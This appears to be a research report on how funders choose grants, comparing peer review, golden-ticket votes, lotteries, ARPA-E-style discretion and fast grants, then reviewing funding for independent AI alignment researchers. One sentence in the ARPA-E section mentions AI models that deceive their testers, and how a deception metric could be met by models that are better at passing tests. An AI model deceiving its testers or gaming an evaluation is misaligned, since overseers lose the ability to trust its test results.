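Averages of unreliable scores can still pick out better projects. Among 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a rank ten percentile points worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 19 percent fewer papers in the most-cited 1 percent. These figures control for the applicant's field, publications, earlier grants and institution, so the panels' rankings added information that a funder could not get from a CV. The scores were most informative among the best-ranked applications, which is some evidence against the idea that panels reject future hits. But the data cover only funded projects, so they cannot show what the rejected ones would have produced.

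Fang and colleagues reanalysed these grants and kept only the 102,740 ranked in the top 20 percent, because few others would be funded today. Within that group, rank explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. Of the grants with a perfect rank, 17 percent produced nothing that anyone cited. Fang and colleagues suggest that panels should only identify the top fifth, and funders could then choose among those at random.

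Even a good judge of long shots would explain little more than one percent of the variation in results. Suppose half of a funder's long shots have a 5 percent chance of success and half have a 1 percent chance, and a panel can tell them apart without error. Its verdicts would explain only 1.4 percent of the variation, because nearly all the projects fail either way. The panel would still be useful, because the projects it preferred would succeed five times as often as the others, even though most of them would fail. Most R01 grants do produce papers, so luck matters less there, and the NIH's panels were probably much less accurate than this hypothetical panel.

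### What applying costs, and who bothers

Panels take up a lot of applicants' time. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, point out that the funder uses proposals only to decide whom to pay. Their model suggests that the effort researchers waste on proposals may be comparable to the total scientific value of the funded research.

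Suppose ten equally good researchers compete for one $100,000 grant. Each has a one in ten chance, so each could reasonably put up to $10,000 worth of work into the proposal. If they all do, their combined work is worth as much as the grant. In practice, planning a project has some value even if it isn't funded, and many application forms are short. But if each of the 581 applications to grantmaking.ai's $1 million round had taken a week, the applicants would have spent about 11 years of work in total, roughly what $1 million pays for at a salary of $90,000. The work of applying also affects what people propose. A researcher with both a steady project and a long shot has little reason to spend a month writing up the long shot, which the panel will probably reject.

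The quality of the judging affects who applies. Ottaviani (2019), in *Resource Allocation across Fields*, notes that some of the largest funders divide their money between fields in proportion to the applications each receives, which gives every field the same success rate. A percentile payline has the same effect. Adda and Ottaviani (2024), in *Grantmaking, grading on a curve, and the paradox of relative evaluation*, analyze how this affects applicants who know roughly how good they are.

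Suppose ten people in a field could apply for grants, and a funder will fund the better half of the applicants. If the panel judges perfectly, the weakest five know they will lose, so they don't apply. The funder then funds only half of the remaining five, so the weaker ones in that group drop out too. This continues until even the best candidates may not apply. If the panel makes mistakes, weak candidates have a chance and keep applying, so strong candidates still have weaker applicants to outrank. A field with worse judging therefore gets more applications and, as a result, more money.

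Adda and Ottaviani tested the prediction using a change in the European Research Council's rule for dividing its budget between fields. A one-standard-deviation increase in the noise of a field's evaluations raised both its applications and its share of the budget by 0.4 standard deviations.

If an alignment funder divided a call between experiments and theory by number of applications, money would shift towards whichever field reviewers judged less reliably. That might well be theory, which has more of the long shots. But because reviewers judge that field less reliably, more of its money would also go to the wrong projects. AI systems that draft proposals could make this worse. In the model, the effort of applying deters hopeless candidates, so when proposals become easier to write, more of these candidates will apply and the panel will have more to read.

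### Judging before the work and after it

Gross and Bergstrom's second explanation for cautious proposals is that reviewers judge them before the work is done. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) compares this with review of finished work. Finished work impresses reviewers most when it changes their minds, so a scientist who expects that kind of review should bet on an idea that they believe and their colleagues doubt. Reviewers of a proposal judge the same bet by their own beliefs, and if they doubt the idea, they expect the project only to confirm their doubts.

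Suppose an applicant gives a long shot a 20 percent chance of success, and the reviewers all give it 1 percent. Before the work, the reviewers value the project at $60,000 and turn it down. If a funder instead promises $1 million for a finished proof, the offer is worth $200,000 to the applicant, twice what the attempt costs. A researcher who agreed with the reviewers would value the offer at $10,000 and do something else. The prize therefore attracts the people most confident in the idea, and they don't have to persuade a panel, though they still need $100,000 to start. Most scientists have to pass both grant review and journal review, which limits them to projects that look promising to others beforehand and still surprise people afterwards.

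Judging scientists by their finished work also favours caution. A later model by Gross and Bergstrom (2024) starts from the fact that outsiders cannot see how hard a scientist worked or how risky the project was. If institutions reward visible results to encourage effort, scientists will choose projects that reliably produce them. A panel that decides on renewals by counting papers creates the same incentive, whereas Manso's model would sometimes have the funder reward an early failure.

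### The case for panels

Reviewers are better at recognising weak proposals than at ranking good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82 percent of the time about whether a poorer application deserved funding, but only 33 to 35 percent of the time about the top-scoring ones. Chance explains part of that gap, because two reviewers who think few applications deserve funding will often reject the same one. Still, a reviewer who knows that someone has already tried a long-shot proof, and where it failed, can save the funder $100,000 in a few minutes.

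Some caution is also justified. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that researchers may overrate their own ideas, which is a reason to set a higher bar for risky ones. Panels also have advantages over a program officer who decides alone, who can favour a friend or may reject a strange proposal for fear of being blamed if it fails. In a panel of twenty, a member who favours a friend has only one vote, and the members share the blame for a failure.

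Panels are most valuable when a project could do harm. Suppose each of five reviewers independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a harmful project. The project gets through 41 percent of the time if any one of them can fund it, but less than 1 percent of the time if it needs three votes. Requiring three votes can also reject most good long shots. If each reviewer has a 20 percent chance of recognising one, it wins funding 67 percent of the time when one supporter is enough, but 6 percent of the time when it needs three. A funder can avoid some of this loss by having the whole panel decide whether a project is safe to fund, and letting one enthusiastic member decide that it is worth trying.

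## Grant designs meant to take more risk

Some funders have changed their review panels' procedures so that a skeptical majority cannot block every high-risk proposal. The smallest change keeps the panel but lets one enthusiastic member overrule it.

### One reviewer with a golden ticket

The Villum Foundation in Denmark made the first awards in its Villum Experiment scheme in 2017. The scheme gives up to 2 million Danish kroner, around $300,000, for up to two years of work on unorthodox ideas in science and engineering. The foundation explains in *Villum Experiment 2025* that panels that decide by consensus may exclude ideas that seem "unripe, too risky and even naive at first glance".

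The Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* describes a review of anonymous proposals. Three members of a panel of 21 rate each proposal separately. Each reviewer can also cast one decisive vote, often called a golden ticket, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that gets one. Staff and advisers read the CVs only at the end, when they can disqualify applicants but cannot move anyone up the ranking.

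Suppose a funder has money for three grants and receives ten proposals, the long shot and nine like the steady project. Three of the five experts read each proposal. Under ordinary scoring the long shot cannot win, because its best possible average is 4.0, which is worse than the steady projects' 3. If reviewers have golden tickets, it wins whenever the optimist is one of its readers, which happens 60 percent of the time. The optimist would use the ticket on the long shot because they think it is worth ten times as much as any steady project.

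A ticket also removes an optimistic reviewer's reason to exaggerate. When funders average reviewers' estimates, a reviewer can inflate theirs to sway the result without giving anything up. But a reviewer with a single ticket can use it on only one project, so they do best by backing the one they actually rate highest.

Tickets also limit the cost of mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 risky proposals, one had a 20 percent chance of success, each of the others had a 1 percent chance, and each expert wrongly saw promise in about five. An expert who recognises the good proposal cannot tell it from those five, so the ticket goes to the right one about one time in six. On average, that $100,000 ticket returns $250,000 of results, while a ticket from an expert who missed the good proposal returns $60,000. If only one of the five experts recognises it, the five tickets together return roughly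 the $500,000 they cost. Averaging the estimates does about as well per dollar, but requires the funder to commit $2.3 million.

A reviewer could still use the ticket to fund a friend. Hiding names makes that harder, though in a field as small as alignment, reviewers will often guess who wrote a proposal. It also helps unknown researchers, because reviewers can't mark them down for lacking a reputation. But Villum asks for a letter from a host institution, which many independent alignment researchers could not supply.

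Tickets suit funders that make many awards, according to CoARA's *Wildcard in the review panel*, a guide from a coalition of research organisations. In the example, five ticket holders could claim all three grants, leaving none to award by the panel's ranking.

Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* describes research the foundation has funded on the scheme's effects. The tickets' effect will be hard to isolate because the scheme also hides applicants' names and asks for unusual ideas. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has begun its own pilot in its technology directorate, according to a report in *Science* by the director of the White House science office (Kratsios, 2026). The directorate's public list of experiments, *TIP Pilot Efforts*, does not include it.

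### Drawing lots among good proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, sometimes fund a few outstanding ones, and choose among the rest at random. The argument for a lottery is that scores near the cutoff mean little, as the evidence from the NIH suggests. If reviewers cannot tell the fifteenth-best proposal from the twenty-fifth, choosing between them at random loses little accuracy and leaves less room for favouritism.

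Funders that award grants by lottery differ in which proposals they enter. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional health research. Reviewers who do not see the applicants' names decide only whether a proposal is viable and could transform its field, and every proposal that passes has the same chance of being funded. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began a lottery trial in 2022 for its small grants, entering every application that meets a quality standard.

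Statisticians at the Swiss National Science Foundation estimate each proposal's rank and a range of uncertainty around it. The foundation funds proposals whose whole range lies above the funding cutoff, rejects those whose whole range lies below it, and draws lots among those whose range includes it.

Most New Zealand applicants who answered a survey accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants, though fewer wanted one for other kinds of grant. The British Academy reported that its awards went to a wider range of institutions and ethnic groups. These results are about fairness and acceptance, not the quality of the research.

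The table compares different draws among the nine steady projects and the long shot, with $300,000 for three grants. The last row adds five weak proposals that also score 6 and are worth $20,000 each.

| How the funder chooses | Long shot's chance of a grant | Expected value of the three grants if its chance of success is 5% | If its chance of success is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores win | 0% | $360,000 | $360,000 |
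| Draw among scores of 4.5 or better | 18% | $392,000 | $349,000 |
| Draw among scores of 6 or better | 30% | $414,000 | $342,000 |
| The same draw with five weak proposals added | 20% | $296,000 | $248,000 |

A lottery among near-ties, like the Swiss one, doesn't help the long shot, because the long shot scores at least a full point below the steady projects. A wider lottery gives it a chance, but also lets in any weak proposal with the same score. The New Zealand test suits long shots better than a score does, because a reviewer who expects an attempt to fail may still agree that it is sensible and that success would matter a lot. But even the widest lottery gives the long shot half the chance that a golden ticket does, because a lottery doesn't use what the optimistic reviewer knows.

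Lotteries can also reduce the work that goes into applications, which is why Gross and Bergstrom suggested them as a remedy for waste. In the earlier contest, ten researchers could put in a total of $100,000 worth of work to win a $100,000 grant. If they only have to meet a set standard to enter a lottery, and that takes each of them $2,000 worth of work, the total falls to $20,000 because further work doesn't improve their odds. But easier applications and better odds also attract more weak candidates, as in Adda and Ottaviani's model.

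### Officials who can start and stop projects

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which supported the research that led to the internet, lets a single program manager decide which projects to fund. Program managers are scientists and engineers on short-term appointments who may ask for outside opinions but need not follow them. Congress copied the model for energy research in ARPA-E, which received its first funding in 2009.

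At ARPA-E, outside experts score proposals and applicants reply to the criticisms, but program directors can depart from the reviews when recommending which to fund. The head of the agency nearly always accepts their recommendations. Directors serve three-year terms, so they have little reason to build a safe record. Each designs a program around a technical target. One program sought electric-car batteries costing $250 or less per kilowatt-hour, when a typical system cost $800 to $1,200.

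Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals submitted to ARPA-E from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency chose 31 percent. Of 165 completed projects, 55 percent would not have been chosen if the agency had picked the proposals with the best average review scores. If program directors had ignored the scores, that share would have been about 69 percent.

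The directors tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supported. When two proposals had the same average score, the one that reviewers disagreed about more was more likely to win. A high top score helped a proposal, while a low bottom score did little to hurt it. A long-shot proposal fits this pattern if one of its reviewers is optimistic about it. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative".

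The projects that directors funded despite low average scores were about as likely as the others to produce a paper, a patent application or a commercial step such as raising private money. This evidence is weak because there were so few projects. The data are compatible with the low-scored projects being 20 percentage points less likely to publish, or 9 points more likely. Projects chosen despite an especially harsh review were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. Nobody knows what the well-scored proposals that directors turned down would have produced, and a few years of papers and patents are a poor guide to whether a project will change the energy system. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

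Officials at ARPA-E can also abandon, shrink or expand a project after it starts, as Goldstein and Kearney (2020) describe in *Know when to fold ‘em*. The option to stop early can make a long shot worth funding. Suppose a full attempt costs $100,000 and, at the pessimists' estimate of a 1 percent chance of success, has expected results worth $60,000. It is not worth funding. But if the first $20,000 stage would expose a fatal flaw in 60 percent of the attempts that are going to fail, the option to stop there lowers the expected cost to about $52,000, and the project becomes worth funding.

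That depends on the official's judgement. If they also stopped one in five of the attempts that would have succeeded, the expected value would fall to $48,000 while the cost stayed almost the same, and the project would no longer be worth funding.

In Manso's model, the threat of ending a project pushes researchers towards safe methods. This is less of a problem at ARPA-E, where the director has already chosen the risky target and the researcher has agreed to pursue it, than for an independent researcher whose only income is the grant. A funder could reduce the problem by continuing to pay the researcher for some months after ending the project, while they look for another.

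Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues conclude that the ARPA model suits research with a clear mission, on early-stage technologies, in fields where existing institutions work poorly. Alignment research meets the last two conditions better than the first. A director can easily check the price of a battery. Halving how often a model deceives its testers is also a measurable target, but researchers could reach it by making a model that is better at passing the tests.

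### Paying a person for years

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH funded the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it, and by 1984 he had strong evidence that it worked. When the reviewers renewed the grant, they wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

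The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder of biomedical research, gives scientists this freedom from the start. In the 1990s it typically appointed them for five years, without tying the money to a project, and let them change direction whenever they liked. Anyone the institute dropped kept some funding for two more years. By contrast, the typical NIH grant lasted three to five years and covered a defined project.

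*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH funding. The study excluded 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group. It then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled HHMI appointees and compared how each group's output changed over time.

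The HHMI appointees published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group, 55 percent more papers in the most-cited 5 percent, and 97 percent more in the most-cited 1 percent. They also published 35 percent more papers that did worse in citations than anything they had written before their appointment. Their topics changed more too, which suggests that they were taking more risks in addition to having more resources.

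The two groups' output stayed similar for about three years, and the HHMI scientists began to pull ahead only after four or five. An independent alignment researcher on a one-year grant would have to apply for more money long before a similar effect could appear.

HHMI could also be picking scientists who were going to do better anyway. Before their appointment, they had already written an average of 8.5 papers in the most-cited 1 percent, against 3.7 for the prizewinners. The statistical weighting corrects only for differences that appear in the data, and the judges may have noticed others, such as a scientist's plan to move into a new field. The extra flops are harder to explain by talent alone. HHMI scientists also received more money, and Azoulay and colleagues found that they published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees.

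It is unclear how widely HHMI's model could be applied. Nintil, a research blog, suspects that the effect is too large to be true and notes that HHMI funds a narrow elite. The institute now gives each scientist roughly $10 million over seven years, which would pay for 100 high-risk projects. Its review panels also take many hours of leading scientists' time.

HHMI judges people by a substantial record, which newcomers to alignment do not have. Its first review is lenient, and output had no detectable effect on who passed, but output mattered a great deal at the second. Judging by output works in a field where a scientist publishes an average of 29 papers in the first five years. A researcher who tried one risky idea a year, each with a 5 percent chance of success, would have a 77 percent chance of no successes after five years. Reviewers would have to judge how well the researcher chose and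 abandoned ideas, perhaps from detailed notes on the failures.

### Deciding in days

In March 2020 Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen decided during a five-minute call to pay for urgent research on Covid-19, according to Fortune (2023). Their scheme, Fast Grants, promised a decision within 48 hours on an application that took less than 30 minutes to complete. It received 4,000 applications in its first week. At half an hour each, these took about one working year in total, compared with more than 300 years if each applicant had spent a month.

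The founders later surveyed the scientists they had funded. Cowen reports in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) that 32 percent said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64 percent said the work would not have happened without it. One grant went to SalivaDirect, a Covid test from Yale that could not get timely funding from the university's own public health school.

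These answers are evidence about what would have happened without the grant, but they come only from grateful winners. Asking rejected applicants whether they found money elsewhere would be a better test. Kratsios says the scheme made quick decisions without significant loss of scientific quality, but the survey did not compare the results with those of slower grants, so it cannot support that claim. The emergency also made judging easier than usual, because everybody agreed on the goal.

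A short application form changes what researchers propose, because a long shot that does not justify a month of writing may well justify half an hour. Quick decisions also make it practical to give $20,000 for a first test of an optimist's reasons for backing an idea, then decide on the rest within days of seeing the result. But speed alone does not get long shots funded. Five experts who doubt an idea after a month will probably doubt it after a day, and reviewers who have only a short form may rely more on reputation.

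### US policy in 2026

The US government now wants its science agencies to try most of these designs. In July 2026 Kratsios proposed putting individual scientists ahead of "legacy institutions" and relying less on consensus panels. He and the White House budget director also sent a memorandum on the agencies' plans for 2028. They called for more grants of at least five years, with all the money set aside in the first year, and for fast grants with applications of a few pages and decisions within a month. They also asked agencies to explore golden tickets and regranting. Agencies had 90 days to write plans for doing this, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a science-policy newsletter.

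Some details could weaken the incentive to take risks. The long grants would come with performance metrics and periodic reviews, after which an agency could withdraw the money. HHMI's experience suggests that the incentive depends a lot on how forgiving the first review is. The individuals whom the policy favours would also still need institutions, because under the memorandum fellows should be able to take their money to "any qualifying institution".

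The largest new programme, NSF's X-Labs, funds organisations. In May 2026 NSF announced $1.5 billion over ten years for these independent teams of full-time researchers and engineers working outside universities. The teams will have freedom over how they work, but will receive money as they reach agreed milestones. By November, NSF had named five topics, including quantum systems and scientific instruments but not AI alignment. An alignment nonprofit with employees resembles an X-Lab much more than a person working alone does.

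NSF is also giving its own staff more influence over ordinary grants. The University of Utah's *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process* describes a policy update that lowers the minimum number of reviews from three to two and lets one of the two come from inside the agency. If two of the five experts read the long shot, the optimist is one of them only 40 percent of the time, but has more influence when present. The long shot then averages 3.0 or 3.5, so it can tie with the steady project, which is impossible with three readers. Using fewer reviewers makes decisions less reliable, which can help a project that most reviewers dislike.

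NSF staff have discretion, but unlike at ARPA-E, the chief science officer has to approve each award they recommend, to check that it fits a 2025 presidential order on grants. A programme officer who wants to back an unpopular idea must therefore also persuade someone whose job includes enforcing the administration's priorities.

Kratsios also wants agencies to run controlled experiments on their own methods. For example, the NIH could choose at random which panels receive golden tickets, then compare the projects they fund. Kevin Boudreau, who led the experiment on novelty in grant review, notes in a survey of such trials that researchers have run few on peer review. A random trial would avoid the main weakness of the HHMI and ARPA-E studies, which compared scientists and projects that were not chosen at random.

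## The record of grants to independent alignment researchers

For years, many independent alignment researchers applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid individuals and organisations to work on global catastrophic risks and, in its later years, mostly on AI. The fund opened in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that encourages people to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. By the time it closed in August 2026, it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each, according to EA Funds, the programme that ran it.

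### Expert managers with other jobs

The fund's managers spent most of their time on other work in the field, such as alignment research or running organisations, and usually worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week. The idea was that someone who does this work every day is better placed than a professional grantmaker to judge an applicant's plan.

In the early years, the managers received few enough applications to discuss them together. They voted on each one separately, then discussed every proposal that at least one of them favored. If the five experts who assessed the long shot had been the managers, it would always have reached the discussion because the optimist would have voted for it, whereas NIH staff would have dropped it because of its average score.

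The fund's early grants were varied. In one 2019 round, it gave $30,000 to Alex Turner for theoretical work on AI systems that accept correction, $39,000 to Robert Miles for videos about alignment, and $28,000 to a project to give copies of a Harry Potter fan novel to winners of mathematics olympiads.

Asya Bergal became chair in 2021. She replaced the three application rounds a year with rolling applications, which attracted projects that could not wait for the next round. The fund grew quickly:

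| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Share funded | 16% | 30% |
| Total given | About $1.3 million | About $9.1 million |
| Average grant | About $38,000 | About $35,000 |

EA Funds still had only one full-time employee, and the part-time managers often left to focus on their main jobs. By 2023 a single manager read most applications, with Bergal as a second reader. Whether the long shot is approved therefore depends much more on who receives it. Only two of the five experts think it is worth its cost, so if one manager decides alone, it has a 40 percent chance of approval. If the chair is one of the other four and must also agree, the chance falls to 10 percent.

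Half of those who applied between January 2022 and April 2023 got an answer within 29 days. Others waited much longer, which raised the average over the fund's whole history to 54 days. Rolling applications contributed to the delays because each proposal had its own deadline, so the managers could no longer set aside a single period to work through a whole round. Bergal (2023) reported that monthly applications rose from 35 in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023.

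The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder had been one of the field's largest donors, so more people turned to the fund while less money was available overall. The fund's managers raised their standard for grants, and Bergal estimated that 28 percent of the grants they had made earlier that year would not have met it.

To save time, Bergal stopped requiring detailed public reports on what the fund had supported and why. She thought making more good grants mattered more than explaining them, but acknowledged that others could reasonably disagree.

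How much time the managers had also affected who got money. One grantmaker in the same network wrote that strangers took much longer to assess than people who had recognisable credentials or were already part of the community. A former manager of the fund decided not to return partly because the money moved mainly within existing social circles, with little supervision. She wanted the fund to hire people with more time and less expertise. A manager who can spend a day on a stranger's proposal may be able to judge it well.

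### Why the managers closed the fund

The fund gave about $5 to $6 million a year until 2024. In 2025 it gave $1.2 million across 20 grants, according to Manifund. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, announced in August 2026 that the managers were stepping back and would close it.

One of Parikh's reasons was that other funders now make many small grants for alignment research, career changes and policy work, whereas few did when the fund started. The managers also had other work they thought was more valuable. Parikh doubted that the field's greatest need was more hours spent evaluating proposals. He thought it was more important for people to notice underrated ideas, and that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to learn to do that.

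He also described legal problems. Most of the fund's grants fitted easily within what its host charity could do, but many of those that excited him most were legally complicated, such as grants to individuals, to companies or for work close to politics. These took far more staff time than their size would suggest and created more risk for the charity. Over time, Parikh began adjusting which grants he would consider to suit the charity's needs. He thought this was a reasonable trade-off for the charity, but he did not want to keep making it himself.

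Legal work, like assessment, costs about the same for a small grant as for a large one. If checking an unusual grant takes $5,000 of staff and lawyers' time, that adds 50 percent to a $10,000 grant but only 0.5 percent to a $1 million one. A funder who wants to avoid this cost can favour larger grants to registered charities, and independent researchers then lose out even if nobody has judged their ideas to be worse.

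### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund on the day it announced the closure. It chose a new name because the old fund's reputation rested on particular managers' judgement. The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously ran the AI grantmaking programme at Astralis. The fund accepts applications at any time from individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with a new idea. EA Funds expects most grants to be under $150,000 and very few to exceed $300,000.

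The fund's main argument is that the field will soon have more money than organisations able to use it. Potential founders have to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job, and a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project happens. EA Funds also argues that open applications bring in projects that no funder would have thought to request. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, by contrast, publishes a list of initiatives for founders to take on.

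EA Funds expects most of the new fund's grants to achieve little and a few big successes to justify the rest. That strategy is risky for a fund that started with about $1 million. If it spent all of that on ten projects like the long shot, each with a 5 percent chance of success, there would be a 60 percent chance that all ten failed. With $4 million, the amount Manifund expects the old and new funds to give together in 2026, the chance that all forty failed would still be 13 percent. EA Funds has asked donors to judge the fund by its quarterly reports, but a few quarters without a success would be very weak evidence that Lundin had chosen badly.

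By 1 November, none of the new fund's grants had appeared in its public database. The fund aims to answer applicants within six to eight weeks but was warning of longer waits. The Long-Term Future Fund's open applications went to Lightcone Commons with the applicants' consent, and several of that fund's former managers evaluate proposals there. Lundin does too, so some of the same people may evaluate someone who applies to both funders.

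### Other ways of choosing

BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants programme started with people it had already taught on its training courses. Its first 77 grants came to a little over $50,000, mostly for course participants and course leaders who needed to pay for computing, according to BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. The programme now takes applications from outsiders too, but people from BlueDot's courses or already active in AI safety are still more likely to win a grant. Teaching people for several weeks gives a funder an inexpensive way to find out who does the work.

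BlueDot pays each Rapid Grant in one lump sum, and the recipient sends a short report within 60 days of finishing the work. The largest grant, $20,000, would pay for the first stage of the high-risk project, a cheap test for a fatal flaw.

BlueDot Impact's larger *Career Transition Grants* pay people to move into AI safety or biosecurity full time. Applicants must provide evidence of recent work and a plan with milestones. Recipients send weekly updates and meet regularly to decide whether to continue, change or narrow their plans. BlueDot expects plans to change and wants recipients to produce something valuable even if the original idea fails. Frequent contact lets the funder see effort directly, so a failed project need not count against the researcher. But someone who has to show progress every week may avoid a problem that could take six months to yield anything.

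In grantmaking.ai's summer 2026 round, individuals could apply for $5,000 to $50,000 without a legal entity. Three reviewers chose the winners: Gavin Leech, a researcher who said he was looking for "weird maybe-cool ideas" among other things; Ryan Kidd, who runs the training programme MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026) promised decisions within about two weeks of the priority deadline. Winners must post public updates every quarter.

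The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, works on a much larger scale. Its Alignment Project has raised £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so about a fifth of the money comes from a company whose models the research may examine. In the first round, AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, and funded 60 projects. If a full proposal takes a week, inviting only 101 saved the other applicants about 13 years of work in total.

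| Programme | Grant size | Time to decide | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022–23 | $35,000 on average | 29 days (median) | 30% |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000; $3,200 on average | About 5 days | Not given |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000; $63,000 on average | About 2 weeks | Not given |
| grantmaking.ai | $5,000 to $50,000; $30,300 on average | About 2 weeks after the priority deadline | 6% |
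| Alignment Project, first round | At most £450,000 on average | Not given | About 7% |

The share of applications funded depended on each funder's budget as well as how strict its judges were. The Long-Term Future Fund set a standard and adjusted it when money became scarce, so it could make more grants when more good applicants applied. The grantmaking.ai round had a fixed $1 million, so every extra applicant reduced everybody else's chances. Funding all 91 applications that its reviewers endorsed, at the average grant size, would have cost about $2.8 million. The round paid out about $1,700 per application received, compared with about $10,400 for the Long-Term Future Fund.

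A one-off round also leaves rejected applicants with no later round to apply to. *We're building grantmaking.ai* set out a plan to give about $1 million a month if the first round went well. Manifund reports that the organisers said in a retrospective on 14 August that they had many ideas but needed time to settle on a plan. They had not announced a second round by November.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit laboratory, takes nominations for its grants instead of open applications. Nominators know the candidates, and researchers don't spend time writing proposals that have no chance of being funded. But a researcher whom no nominator has met cannot be considered, and a low rejection rate would not show how many researchers are excluded this way.

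Location can also rule people out. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries, including China, India and Russia, which excludes many people with the mathematical training that alignment research needs.

### What became of the grantees

Several of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees went on to do well-known work. Looking back in 2023, Bergal considered the grants to Robert Miles, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy and MATS, Kidd's training programme for new alignment researchers, to be among the great ones. The fund's *December 2021* (2021) report highlights $50,000 for John Wentworth's alignment research, which a private donor paid on the fund's recommendation. Wentworth was still receiving grants in 2026, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a new recommendation that year over his public statements.

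Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes the later careers of four people who received its career grants, all of whom were still working on AI safety or closely related risks. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft, took a master's degree, and helped create a widely used test of whether people can trick chatbots into harmful answers. She now studies misalignment at the UK AI Security Institute. Bryce Cai joined SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Robi Rahman works on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cecil Abungu used a second grant for a PhD on law and AI. Coefficient Giving handed the grant programme over to BlueDot in September 2026.

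The funder chose these four examples, so they cannot show how often its grants work. They also show grants helping people move into a job or a degree rather than supporting long-term independent research. A funder could have an excellent record of this kind without having paid anyone to try something like the long shot.

Even the good outcomes might have happened without the money. Cai estimated that without his grant, he would have moved into AI safety several months later. Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* similarly credits the first funding for Timaeus, an alignment research group, with speeding up its work by months. If a $63,000 grant, the average size of BlueDot's career grants, only brings someone's move into the field forward by four months, the funder has paid for four months of extra work at a rate of $189,000 a year. That may still be worth the price for an exceptional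 researcher, but it achieves much less than a grant that creates a career.

Grantees' own reports have gaps as well. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs a small-grants programme for many kinds of project and publishes updates one and three years later. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, he noted that many grantees had not replied, in some cases because his request had gone to their spam folders. If 20 out of 40 grantees reply and 15 of them report success, the true success rate could be from 38 to 88 percent.

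Funders also have reasons to keep their assessments private. Managers at EA Funds once said they would probably not publish some reviews of past grants, because the reviews would show which grantees they thought had done badly. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed how the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees from 2018 and 2019 had done, but reviewing grantees alone cannot show how they would have done without the money.

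Measuring the effect of grants requires tracking rejected applicants too. Suppose a funder gives 100 people $63,000 each, and 60 of them are working in alignment two years later. It seems to have paid $105,000 for each researcher. But if 50 of every 100 similar applicants who were rejected are also working in the field, the grants added only 10 researchers, at $630,000 each. Without data on rejected applicants, a funder cannot tell whether its money changed people's careers or its managers just picked people who would have succeeded anyway. It also cannot learn which good projects it turned down, so a critic who thinks its reviewers are too cautious cannot prove it.

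Applicants near the cutoff would make the best comparison because they are the most alike. The grantmaking.ai reviewers endorsed 58 applications that they did not fund, and the organisers promised to make applications, reviews and decisions public, so anyone could look up what those applicants did next. Some may have found money elsewhere, because Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, and this would make the grants look less useful than they were. The reviewers may have funded the strongest of the 91, which would make the grants look more useful. A lottery among the 91 would have removed this second problem.

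The sample is also small. With 33 people funded and 58 not, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points in how many stayed in the field could easily be due to chance. The Long-Term Future Fund's 878 applicants in the year to March 2023 could reveal a difference of about 7 points, and some of them applied more than four years ago, so there has been time to see what they did next. The fund also raised its standard in late 2022, and 28 percent of its earlier grants would have failed the new one. The managers had rated the people who received those grants about as highly as some of those they rejected a few months later, so comparing the two groups would be useful. Anyone with the fund's records could look up both.

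## Regranting: giving individual experts their own budgets

In regranting, a donor gives an individual expert a budget, and the expert decides how to spend it. This relies on one person's judgement by design. In the Long-Term Future Fund's last years, an applicant's chances also depended heavily on which manager read the proposal.

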